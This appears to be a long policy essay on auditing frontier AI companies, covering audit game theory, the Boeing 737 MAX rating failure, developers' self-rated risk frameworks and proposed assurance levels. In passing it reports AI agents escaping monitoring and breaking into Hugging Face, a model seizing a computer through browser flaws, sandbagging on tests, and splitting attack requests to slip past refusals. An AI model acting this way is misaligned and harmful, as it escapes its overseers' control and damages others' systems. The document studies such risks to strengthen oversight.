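Suppose an audit costs $1 million and always catches a false report, and that catching one prevents $20 million of harm. If companies always lied, the auditor would always audit, so the companies would stop lying. The auditor would then save money by not auditing, and the companies would start lying again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. The auditor audits just often enough to make lying unprofitable, which is the rate given by the deterrence condition. Companies lie 5% of the time, because at that rate an audit prevents $1 million of harm on average, which equals its cost.

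If the harm rises to $200 million, companies lie only 0.5% of the time, but the auditor audits exactly as often as before. The audit rate stays the same because, in this game, it depends on what the companies themselves stand to gain or lose, and the harm to the public changes only how often they lie.

This strange result depends on the auditor being unable to commit to an audit policy in advance. A regulator often can, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the auditing institution announces its policy and sticks to it. An announced audit rate slightly above the threshold then deters lying completely, however much harm a lie would have done. The public stakes still determine whether deterrence is worth paying for and how hard an auditor should look for honest mistakes and complacency, which no threat of punishment will reliably prevent.

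In a 1979 model by the economist Robert Townsend, a borrower knows how much a project earned, and the lender can find out only by paying to check. If the lender must decide in advance which reports to check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The lender checks only when the borrower claims to have earned too little to repay in full, because that is the only claim a dishonest borrower would want to make. Applied to safety, this result suggests checking reported passes more than reported failures.

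But checking every suspicious report is often wasteful. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that a principal can generally do better by checking such reports at random and rewarding people found honest in an audit. If the penalty for a lie is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Auditing all of 100 reports instead of a random 10 would then cost ten times as much without deterring anyone else.

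Random checks also have to cover the other lies a person could switch to. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, or fake income at a cost of 0.3. With a 5% chance of detection for either lie, overstating assets has the lowest expected cost. If the lender raises the chance of detection for assets to 30% and leaves income at 5%, the expected cost of overstating assets rises to 0.8, but that of faking income stays at 0.4, so the applicant fakes income instead of earning the credential. Detection rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income would stop both lies. Higher rates would only add expense and false accusations.

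Nuclear inspectors have ways to close such gaps. A state could move plutonium from one plant to another between visits so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time. At some fuel plants, it requires operators to keep submitting data to an electronic mailbox and then sends inspectors at random with little warning, so operators commit to their figures before knowing whether anyone will check them. AI developers could similarly record test results with an outsider as they come in, before learning which ones an auditor will examine.

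### Where strict proportionality goes wrong

Even an auditor who knows the stakes exactly doesn't need to increase the work in proportion to them. Suppose a cheating company would falsify a tenth of the records in a large archive. An auditor who checks 22 records at random would have about a 10% chance of missing all the false ones. If the harm from missing them is a thousand times greater, the auditor can keep the expected harm the same by reducing that chance to 0.01%, which takes 88 records, only four times as many.

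Checking more records reduces the chance of missing an error only if the auditor's method can reveal that kind of error. If the method has a 1% chance of failing altogether, no number of records will reduce the overall chance of a miss below 1%. At very high stakes, the money is better spent on a different method, or on a second auditor who doesn't share the first one's assumptions, than on checking more records.

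Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, proved that dividing auditing effort in proportion to harm is not always best. Their auditor receives statistics about several harms that an AI system causes, such as wrongly rejecting applicants from particular groups. A trusted service adds random noise to each statistic to protect the people in the data. The auditor has a limited privacy budget, which limits the overall accuracy of the statistics, and a limited capacity to follow up on the findings. The developer sees how the auditor has divided the budget and the follow-up capacity among the harms, and puts more effort into reducing the harms that the auditor can see best.

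In the counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, so a proportional rule splits the privacy budget evenly between them. But one harm is easier to measure. With half the budget, its statistic reaches 86% of its maximum informativeness, compared with 63% for the other. A little more accuracy therefore helps more with the harm that is harder to measure, so the auditor should move some of the budget there.

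The proof shows only that such cases exist. The auditor's score measures the remaining harm, weighted by how poorly the auditor can see it. In this example, moving a tenth of the first harm's budget to the second improves that score by only about 0.5%. But in simulations where some harms mattered more than others, Burnat and Davidson's method improved the score by 13–20% over dividing effort in proportion to each harm's importance. Their model assumes that the developer knows the auditor's plan, responds perfectly, and can't tamper with the statistics, and that the two sides interact only once. Nobody has tested whether real developers behave this way.

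In an example from the same paper, one of three equally large harms is three times as important as each of the others. Giving it 60% of the follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget improves the score by 17% compared with an equal split. So the paper is evidence against a rigid formula, but not against doing more where the stakes are high.

Strict proportionality is best in some settings. The IAEA's 1982 manual also analyses sampling as a game in which a state chooses which items to falsify and inspectors try to limit the damage from its best choice. In this game, inspectors should divide their checks almost exactly in proportion to the amount of nuclear material in each group of items. This works because a kilogram is equally useful to the state wherever it comes from, and inspectors can recognise a falsified item equally well in every group. Neither condition is likely to hold for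 an AI company, whose claims differ greatly in how tempting they are to falsify and how easily an outsider can check them.

### A random minimum everywhere

The manual's example of a fuel plant also shows why a small amount of checking is worth doing even where little is at stake. The plant has seven groups of items, and inspectors sample enough from each to have at most a 5% chance of missing a loss of 1,500 kg, however the state spreads the theft across the groups. In one case, the state takes between 80 and 600 kg from each of five groups. Inspectors then have at least a 30% chance of missing the theft in any single group, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

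One of the groups consists of 2,770 small items that together contain 1,200 kg of uranium, less than 0.3% of the plant's total. Inspectors check only three of these items, but those three checks are by far the most valuable in the plant. If inspectors skipped this group to save effort, the state could take all 1,200 kg without risk and would need only 300 kg from elsewhere. The chance of missing the theft would then rise from 5% to 55%.

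Das and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the least valuable reports. In their model, an auditor who can't check enough to deter every lie should make all the tempting lies about equally profitable and ignore the rest. Suppose three false reports would gain a company $10 million, $4 million and $1 million, and a company caught lying loses the gain and pays a fine of the same size. If the auditor checks 40% of reports of the first kind and 25% of the second, either lie is worth $2 million on average. No company would then choose the $1 million lie, even though the auditor never checks for it.

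This saves money if the auditor knows how much a company would gain from each lie and if companies file false reports only for gain. A safety auditor usually knows much less. A report that earns a company almost nothing may also conceal an honest mistake with terrible consequences, and nobody will find the mistake if auditors ignore such reports. Checking some reports at random is a cheap precaution against both problems, though the number can be small where audits are expensive and the possible harm is limited.

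Random checks can also measure how common false reports are, as they did for Danish taxpayers. If one claim in twenty were false and the auditor could recognise the false ones, a random sample of 60 claims would reveal at least one more than 95% of the time. An auditor who checks only suspicious claims can't estimate how many of the rest are false. There are so few frontier developers that choosing companies at random makes little sense, but an auditor can choose claims, transcripts and dates at random within each company.

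Random checks alone are a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. Anthropic found four in about 481 million transcripts. By the nuclear inspectors' formula, a purely random search would have to cover about 254 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four incidents. The auditor therefore has to concentrate on the transcripts where serious misbehaviour is most likely, and check a smaller random sample of the rest to find out what the targeted search misses.

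Likewise, if auditors examine only the claims that someone has labelled high-stakes, they will never discover which other claims should have had that label.

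## What if the company being checked also decides how high the stakes are?

Auditing in proportion to the stakes requires someone to decide how high the stakes are, and in frontier AI that is usually the developer. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which ten could do great harm. They rate eight of these as dangerous but, through complacency, rate the other two as harmless. If auditors examine only the models rated dangerous, they will miss the two that the developers misjudged, however thoroughly they audit the eight that the developers were already worried about.

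A dishonest company also has a reason to rate its stakes too low, because a low rating spares it both the safeguards and the audit. If nobody checks low ratings, the chance of catching a false one is close to zero, and even a very large fine will not deter companies from giving one.

### How Boeing rated a flight control system

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft because of false readings from a single sensor on each plane. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

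Engineers rate each possible failure of an aircraft by its consequences, and the rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Usually, a "major" failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed the system to rely on one sensor.

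That rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. Federal guidelines assume that they will respond to such a fault within four seconds, as Business Jet Traveler noted in its account of the congressional investigation. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

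MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

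The FAA had let selected Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it eventually let them approve MCAS too. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Congressional investigators saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

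Boeing had a large financial interest in a low rating, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The investigators' preliminary report, which Good Morning America quotes, concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and more pilot training. Democratic staff inferred this motive, and the engineers who set the rating may simply have misjudged how pilots would react. But Boeing did admit in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

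Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee staff, 2020) took this as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed in less than five months. An auditor who checked MCAS only against the requirements for a failure classed as "major" might have passed it too.

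Congress changed the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, so disclosure depends on what the system can do rather than on how the manufacturer rates it. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, and it must approve each of the manufacturer's employees who acts on the FAA's behalf. Manufacturers' staff still do much of the certification work.

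### Who decides that an AI model is dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

OpenAI decides in advance what scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then runs the tests. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the scores along with any other evidence. If the scores are low, the group may recommend no further action. If it has doubts, it can ask for deeper research, which may include tests by outsiders. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions,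 and the board can reverse them.

No outsider has a vote on how high the stakes are. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. A low score on the company's own tests can therefore remove both the need for safeguards and the reason for outside testing.

OpenAI can also move the thresholds. In August 2026, as its models approached the Critical level, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had a good reason, since the 2025 version didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. But if a company can change a threshold just as it reaches it, someone outside the company needs to compare the old threshold with the new one.

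Anthropic has also made these decisions itself. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Its 2026 system cards and risk reports still give the company's own verdicts, although METR has reviewed some of them.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A developer can choose to rate a model as dangerous only when tests show that it is, or to do so whenever tests fail to rule out danger. Suppose the tests of the 100 models in the first example give these results.

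| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of danger | 4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 18 |
| No sign of danger | 1 | 72 |

Of ten dangerous models, developers that wait for proof of danger identify four. Developers that take the precautionary approach identify nine, but also apply expensive safeguards to 18 harmless models.

OpenAI took the precautionary approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model High for cyberattacks because it had passed all three relevant tests, but stressed that passing them did not prove it had the dangerous capability.

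In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, the stricter controls might have come 25 days later.

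Both ratings were unwelcome and costly, so companies that rate themselves don't always choose the convenient answer. But in the September post, OpenAI also judged its own safeguards good enough to release Astra.

The precautionary approach still depends on the company's choice of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor had avoided a High rating because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. Other tests may have separated the two models more clearly, but a company that wanted a lower rating could get one by setting the passing score slightly higher.

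A company can also err on the side of caution with one danger and not another. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But its August 2026 verdict on AI research relied on a best estimate just below the threshold, despite the company's private doubts. Under the standard it used for Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

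### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards required for a model with a High cyber rating. If staff use the model on a large scale inside the company, these include protection against misalignment, in case the model deceives OpenAI or acts against the company's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection.

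OpenAI replied that it needed the protection only if a dangerous cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card.

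The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition. The literal text therefore favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI may have intended its own reading when it wrote the framework, but it published that reading only alongside the model the reading was meant to excuse.

OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. It rated the model High for cyberattacks because it could not rule the danger out, but left out a safeguard because nobody had proved the model autonomous. If it had treated autonomy as cautiously as cyberattacks, it would have needed either the safeguard or much stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability.

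The allegation matters legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents, which had reportedly worked on their own for days, broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI admitted that the model that escaped was never monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The incident involved newer models, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But it shows that the kind of safeguards in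 dispute mattered within six months.

Several experts thought the July models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about this. One version of the threshold requires attacks "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the July attack might not meet that requirement. In August OpenAI confirmed that it had rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but its post gave no rating for the more capable, unreleased one.

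### Triggers that the company doesn't control

An audit trigger based on revenue is hard to dispute, but it misses small companies with dangerous models. The computing power used for training is a better guide to what a model can do, and is known before anyone has tested the model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train could be matched in just over three years with a tenth as many, and a trigger fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the new model.

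On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common capability thresholds for the industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

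Perplexity is more precise than a panel's judgment, but using it still leaves the rating to the company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different developers are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

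An outside body could instead run its own tests on every new model and call for an audit when the scores are high. It would need access to models before release, and to models that a company uses only internally. It would also have to keep changing the tests so that developers couldn't train models to do badly on them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that incidents and major changes should also trigger a review, and that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. The second rule would have cancelled Boeing's original assessment of MCAS when the permitted tail movement more than quadrupled, provided Boeing reported the change.

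An incident is harder to explain away than a test score, but it may come too late, and the response may be too weak. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing did not change MCAS, Good Morning America reported. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Incident triggers also reward companies that don't look for incidents.

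### Presumptions against the company

A regulator could presume that every frontier model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. In the example of 100 models, that would mean full scrutiny for the 23 with ambiguous results as well as the four with clear evidence of danger. A company that hadn't looked for problems would also face full scrutiny, because it would have no evidence to offer. But somebody has to decide what evidence is enough, and if the developer decides, it is again setting the stakes for its own audit. The presumption is also hard on small developers, which may have harmless models but not the staff to prove it. And one dangerous model in the example would still pass, because its tests showed no sign of danger.

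Courts sometimes assume that evidence a party withholds or destroys would have hurt its case. An auditor could draw a similar adverse inference when a company refuses access. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 have something to hide and half of them refuse, while a tenth of the other 90 refuse to protect trade secrets or security. Of the 14 companies that refuse, five, or 36%, have something to hide, compared with 6% of those that cooperate. Refusal therefore justifies a higher rating and a deeper audit, but it is too weak to support a finding against the company, because nine of the 14 that refuse have nothing to hide.

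The inference is fairer if the company could have shown the evidence to an auditor bound to secrecy, but it doesn't help when the auditor doesn't know what to request. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so pilots had no reason to ask about it.

### People inside the company

Employees may know that a rating is wrong. Numerous whistleblowers contacted the House committee about the 737 MAX, but its investigation began only after the second crash. A Boeing employee raised concerns in 2016, years before the investigation, but only inside the company.

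OpenAI's framework lets employees report possible violations and request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. That gives more people a chance to spot a bad rating, but their reports go to the company that made the rating. Legal protection for employees who go to a regulator would help, though it can't fully protect their careers. The 2020 aviation reform extended such protection to aircraft manufacturers' staff.

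### Outside review of the rating itself

An auditor could check every rating, including the low ones, before deciding which models need a full audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an outsider could have decided before release whether the framework required protection against misalignment, and what evidence would show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Combined with random audits of models rated harmless, such outside checks are probably the most direct answer to self-rating.

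An outside review can be slow and inconclusive. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its threshold for AI research. A reviewer can still insist that a company treat an uncertain case as a possible crossing.

The reviewer also has to be able to resist the company. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Even an independent reviewer can approve a rating that no longer fits the product if they see only what the company supplies. The FAA's engineers did this when they assessed MCAS without knowing how powerful it had become.

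## What must an auditor see and do to confirm a claim about an AI system?

The evidence a reviewer needs beyond the documents a company supplies depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says of a new model, "This model cannot give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack, and we followed our release procedure." By late 2026 OpenAI could not have said this of its most capable models, which it rated High or Critical for cyberattacks, but a developer might still say it of a smaller one. Checking the first half of the claim requires evidence of what the model can do, while checking the second requires evidence of what people in the company did.

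The auditor has to settle what the claim's terms mean before testing anything. "Cannot" might mean that the model lacks the skill, or that safeguards stop it from using the skill. "Meaningful help" might mean saving a professional hacker an afternoon or enabling a beginner to shut down a hospital. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so nobody can change what counts as a serious attack after seeing the results.

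The table compares their four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
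| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; sample logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full, training data, internal messages and all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
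| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and unannounced visits | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level measures confidence, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead combines access and compliance in one rating. Under that scheme, a company gets the lowest of four ratings if the auditor lacks the access to assess even one stage of the system's life. A developer that withheld its release records would get that rating even if its model were harmless.

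### Level 1: a few weeks with the model

At level 1, the auditor tests the model on hacking tasks that the company hasn't seen, both with and without its safety filters. A low score with the filters on may show only that the model refuses. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks but refuses 95% of requests, it will score 3%, but an attacker who gets around the refusals will have a model that solves 60%. To find out what the model can do at worst, auditors also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse.

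Even a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is incapable of an attack. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor may also have missed skills that appear only with better tools or extra training. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest example of a level 1 conclusion: in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

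For the second half of the claim, the auditor reads the documents the company provides, interviews a few key people and otherwise relies on signed statements. This might reveal that the release policy requires approval from a committee that doesn't exist, but it would not reveal that a real committee approves everything.

### Level 2: several months with the records

At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to check whether the company ran them as described and reported them fairly. Suppose the company ran 50 tests and misreported five. An auditor who reruns ten at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If the company misreported only one, the chance falls to 20%, so the auditor should always rerun the tests on which the verdict depends and choose the others at random. The auditor can also remove every safeguard and examine some of the model's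 inner workings for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The auditor then has to confirm that customers get the model that passed. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the difficulty of making safety tests deception-proof as the "Volkswagen problem". Mismatches can also be innocent, since providers sometimes switch to a weaker model when their servers are overloaded.

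An auditor can test whether the public service runs the audited model by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer comes back. Suppose the audited model starts its answer to a prompt with a particular word 30% of the time, and the public one does so 40% of the time. If the two models were the same, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven with 100 answers from each, and almost never with 1,000. Brundage and colleagues caution that the limits of such fingerprinting are poorly understood, and that there has been little research on whether it can detect changes to filters or to a model's standing instructions.

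To check the release procedure, the auditor reads checklists, records of concerns that staff raised with managers, and the messages in which managers approved the launch. The auditor also compares dates, because managers who approved the release before the last test results arrived can't have considered those results. Interviews help the auditor judge how far practice matches the documents, especially if the auditor talks to people from the safety, security, policy and product teams separately.

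None of this shows whether the people who approved the release understood what they were approving. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that no existing proposal would audit their understanding. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research, because a manager may approve an analysis that no one in the company fully understands.

A level 2 audit should catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas it samples. It will probably miss problems elsewhere, and a patient company could hide a dangerous model from it.

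### Levels 3 and 4: looking for what the company left out

Level 3 auditors would look for models that a developer had left off its list, as Iraq left out its enrichment programme. They would do this partly through compute accounting, which compares a developer's computing power with the work it says it did.

Suppose a company's chips can perform 10²⁶ operations a month and its records account for 97% of them. The remaining 3% is 3 × 10²⁴ operations a month. At that rate, training a secret model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take almost three years, but one that needed 10²⁴ would take ten days. Compute accounting can therefore rule out large secret models but not small ones. It also does little to detect dangerous acts that need hardly any computing power, such as switching off a filter or carrying a model out of the building on a USB stick.

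At Level 3, the auditor has continuing access to internal messages and the right to examine any decision, so it can check the release procedure while the company is deciding instead of reconstructing the decision months later. Automated monitoring would report when a model's behaviour changed or when unexplained training began.

At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams check the same facts, chips report what they are running, and inspectors destroy a few chips to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for revealing undisclosed computing power. Companies could also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might prove that a particular model got a particular test score without showing anyone the model. These proofs still need too much computing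 power to be practical at scale.

Brundage and colleagues are thinking partly of treaties, since the United States and China would each want such proof before relying on the other's promises.

### How much does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from the deep access that companies resist giving. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how far into a model it could see and how many queries it could make. They compared the results on three tasks.

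In the first task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different query, and deep access was decisive. In the second, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one layer of the model's inner workings was crucial, but further layers added little. On kinds of lies the auditors hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but more computing power did.

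The first two tasks used small models that the researchers built, and none of the tasks measured hacking ability. The auditors also learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have. But the results suggest that an auditor refused deep access can sometimes compensate with more testing when measuring what a model does, though much less easily when checking whether the company has tampered with the evidence. The four assurance levels raise all their requirements together, so they may require more access than some questions need.

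### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still misjudge the danger the company poses. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining one model and overlooking riskier ones. An accurate audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would not have covered the more capable, unreleased OpenAI model that also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers keep many unreleased versions, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

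Configuration drift occurs when a model's surroundings change but the model doesn't. A model that passes its hacking tests without an internet connection may become dangerous once the company lets it browse the web and run programs. The company could truthfully say it was still using the model the auditor approved.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to write an attack program but agree to write each of a dozen harmless-looking pieces for a user who spreads the requests over several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this method before anyone saw it in real use. Conversely, strong controls may keep a worrying model from doing much harm.

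Auditors have little experience of testing an AI system as an integrated whole. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on such audits, found that more than 66% of them were concepts or proposals. Most lacked an independent external auditor, and the review concluded that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

The last error is to check security in the wrong place. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and filters, but store the model on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copied the model from that server could run it without the filters. An auditor who had tested only the public service would have confirmed safeguards that did not apply to the stolen copy. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

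These errors are a strong reason to audit companies as well as models. They also make audits longer and harder to define, because an auditor can always find another system to examine.

### Why audit findings expire

AI companies change their products far more often than aircraft makers do. If there is a 5% chance each week of a change that would invalidate a finding, the finding has a 57% chance of still holding after eleven weeks and a 7% chance after a year. A finding can also stop holding when the company changes nothing, because outsiders may discover a better way to get the model to attack something.

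Brundage and colleagues therefore want the frequency of checks to depend on how quickly things change. Management and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor might examine them once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would each prompt a review, and automated monitors would watch the public service continuously. For the hacking claim, the auditor's assessment of the release committee might remain valid for a year, but the verdict on the model might become outdated if the developer adds a single tool.

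Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A significant change to any of these would prompt a new review, but there is no agreed definition of "significant". Auditors would never finish if they had to review every small update, but reviewing only major releases would let a company change a model's behaviour substantially through a series of minor updates.

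### Which level for which stakes?

Brundage and colleagues link the levels to both kinds of stakes. Lower levels suit cases where the harm from a mistaken audit would be smaller than the cost of a deeper one. Higher levels suit risks that worry the public more and situations where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might include, for example, any company that had built a system within three months of the best during the previous year. They don't say which risk requires which level. They think further rules would be premature because many factors affect the choice and auditors have little experience.

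This is reasonable, but it means the scheme doesn't yet match auditing to the stakes very closely. A developer's distance from the frontier only roughly indicates how dangerous its models are, and it doesn't reflect how well the developer guards them or how much the developer gains from a favourable audit.

Suppose a level 1 all-clear has a 2% chance of being false, and a false one would cause $10 billion of harm on average. The expected harm is then $200 million. If level 2 costs $500,000 more, it pays for itself by preventing just one in 400 of the false all-clears that get past level 1. When the potential harm is this large, even a small improvement in detection is worth the money. But to choose between level 2 and level 3, a regulator would need to know how many false claims each one catches. Unlike the nuclear inspectors' three levels, the AI levels have no detection rates, and nobody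 has run the trials that could provide them.

### Have the dates held?

Level 2 was expected to be feasible by the middle of 2026, provided that companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. As of the end of November, no auditor appears to have published a report graded at that level. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close in duration and in access to internal data and staff, but METR examined only one question, while level 2 also covers the company's broader safety practices. Level 2 may still be feasible, because METR and others have tried many of the techniques separately, though nobody seems to have combined them in a full audit.

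Most outside work was much shallower. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, notes that outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days to test the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra and had to narrow its assessment. OpenAI had agreed to five days, and the evaluators' own voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

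The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was also brief. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The inquiry fell short of level 2 in time and scope, even though the attack was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

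Evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they work with companies or what their reports must include. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

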